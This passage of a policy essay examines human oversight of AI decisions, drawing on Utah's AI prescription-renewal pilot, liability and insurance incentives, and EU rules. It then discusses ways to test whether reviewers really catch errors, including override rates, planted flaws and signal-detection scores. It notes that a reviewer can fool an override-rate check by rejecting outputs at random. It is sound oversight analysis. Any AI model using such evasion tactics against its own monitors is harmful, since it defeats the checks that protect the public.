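Some regulators have instead allowed AI to act without a clinician's review. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding riskier categories such as painkillers. Under the announced terms, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and the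 system could then renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's prior approval. The company also obtained malpractice insurance that covered the AI.

Here the amount of prior review does not grow with use. With ten classes of drug, doctors would check 2,500 renewals in advance, whether the system later issued 10,000 or a million.

A clean record over 250 renewals is also limited evidence of safety. If doctors find no serious errors in *n* cases, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3 ÷ *n*. For 250 cases that is 1.2%, or 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean cases. The renewals may be far safer than that, since the patients have usually taken the drug before, but 250 reviews aren't enough to show it. Reviewing samples of later renewals would matter more than the initial approval.

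### What liability and insurance pay for

Even where no law requires a reviewer, a firm may hire one to avoid paying for the AI's mistakes. For a single output, review saves more than it costs when:

**error rate × detection rate × compensation × chance of having to pay > cost of review**

Suppose that a reviewer catches 60% of errors and that each review costs $20.

| Invented case | Error rate | Compensation per error | Chance of having to pay | Saved per review | Worth $20? |
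|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims struggle to prove their case | 1% | $5,000 | 30% | $9 | No |
| The law makes proof easier | 1% | $5,000 | 80% | $24 | Yes |
| The AI also improves | 0.2% | $5,000 | 80% | $4.80 | No |
| Errors do ten times the damage | 0.2% | $50,000 | 80% | $48 | Yes |

The EU is making product liability claims easier to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the directive includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective or caused the harm, for instance where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Defendants can rebut these presumptions. But product liability falls mainly on manufacturers, which may prefer to spend money on better software than on reviewers at their customers' offices. Stronger liability could therefore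 lead to more human review at first and less once the software has improved.

A signature can also be worth buying when it prevents no errors. In the earlier case with a 1% error rate and an 80% chance of having to pay, the firm pays an average of $40 in compensation per output without review. A quick approval that costs $1 and catches nothing would cut that average to $20 if it shifted enough blame to the reviewer to halve the firm's chance of paying.

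| Arrangement | Total cost if a signature halves the firm's chance of paying | Total cost if a signature makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $40 | $40 |
| Signature only | $21 | $41 |
| Full review | $28 | $36 |

The firm pays for only a signature in the first case and for a full review in the second. Elish's moral crumple zone therefore results partly from how courts assign blame. If courts gave a firm no credit for an approval made without enough time for a proper review, the cheapest lawful arrangement in this example would also be the safest.

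Insurance also affects a firm's incentive to have people check AI. If an insurer charges the same premium whether or not anyone checks, the firm pays the whole cost of checking and the insurer gets the benefit. The insurer can correct this by offering a discount for good review or refusing cover without it. The firm will then buy whatever evidence of review the insurer accepts, which may be a list of reviewers' names or a measured rate of catching errors. If the insurer thinks the AI is safe enough alone, it can cover the AI without requiring a doctor to approve each decision, as in Utah.

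### Scrutiny or a signature

European data-protection law shows why the wording of a mandate matters. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Baum and Laux read it as a test of whether a human was present in the decision chain, while the AI Act requires effective oversight. They argue that a well-run switch under the AI Act may protect people better than a formal gate under the GDPR.

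Inspectors still need a way to check whether oversight is "effective". Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises an interview with Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden, and her chapter on Article 14, which groups the article's requirements by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. For example, a benefits officer may understand the computer's decision well and have full power to overturn it, but two minutes per case is too little time to review it properly. Fink says that making officials accountable without giving them the time or understanding to influence decisions sets them up for failure.

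Fink doubts that checking accuracy is the best use of people. She thinks they are not very good at it, but that they can give someone affected by a decision a hearing. Her view of accuracy is probably too general, since experiments find that experience and direct knowledge of a case help. But hearings would take much less work than checking every decision. If a tax office makes a million automated decisions and 2% of taxpayers contest theirs, half-hour hearings would take 10,000 hours, while checking every decision for five minutes would take more than 83,000. Hearings would miss errors that nobody complains about, such as refunds that are too large, so the office would still need another check on accuracy.

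Regulators could ask for better training instead. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the EDPS, the data-protection authority for EU institutions, recommends that operators have adequate training, the necessary expertise and suitable intentions. These recommendations are not binding, as Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* notes. Training records are easy to inspect, but they don't show whether anyone catches errors. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines the legal implications of the Act's reference to automation bias. A duty to make overseers aware of the bias is modest, since even trained doctors in the Pakistan trial followed wrong advice.

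McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has specified how companies should meet the oversight duty or how anyone will enforce it. This may change, because the Commission is due to issue guidelines on both articles. McClune also cites a report that several contractors paid by OpenAI to grade its model's answers lost their jobs for letting AI do the grading, so paying for human review does not guarantee that a person does it.

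An inspector could use a checklist or test whether oversight works. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares these approaches and finds that tests of effectiveness are costly. A cheap first step is to check how often reviewers overrule the system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing, whatever the official procedure. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and a competent reviewer catches 60% of its errors, she should overrule it in about 1.2% of cases. The chance that she overrules nothing is about 30% over 100 cases, but 0.24% over 500. Five hundred approvals in a row would therefore be good grounds for an investigation. But a reviewer who knew about the test could pass it by occasionally rejecting an output at random.

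Planted errors are harder to fool. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites the requalification of nuclear reactor operators, who have to deal with simulated abnormal events. It proposes scoring reviewers for false alarms as well as misses, using a standard measure of how well someone can tell errors from correct work:

**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs has a *d′* of about 1.9. A second reviewer who catches 80% but wrongly flags 30% has a *d′* of only about 1.4. The second reviewer catches more errors because she flags outputs more readily, and a rule based only on catches would reward her for doing so.

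The same work recommends testing whether reviewers can cope when their tools fail. In its illustration, an organisation detects 91.1% of errors with its automated checker and 50% without it, at the same rate of false alarms. An inspector who tested the organisation only with the checker running would not know how well its people detect errors on their own. Pistillo and colleagues would also test AI developers with planted flaws, measuring the share that automated monitors and human reviewers each miss.

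Rules of this kind would protect the public better than a required signature but would do less to protect experts' jobs. A firm that had to catch 90% of serious errors could use experienced reviewers, software or both, and would probably choose the cheapest option. If software alone could meet the target, the firm would have to keep human reviewers only if a separate rule required them, such as California's on medical necessity.
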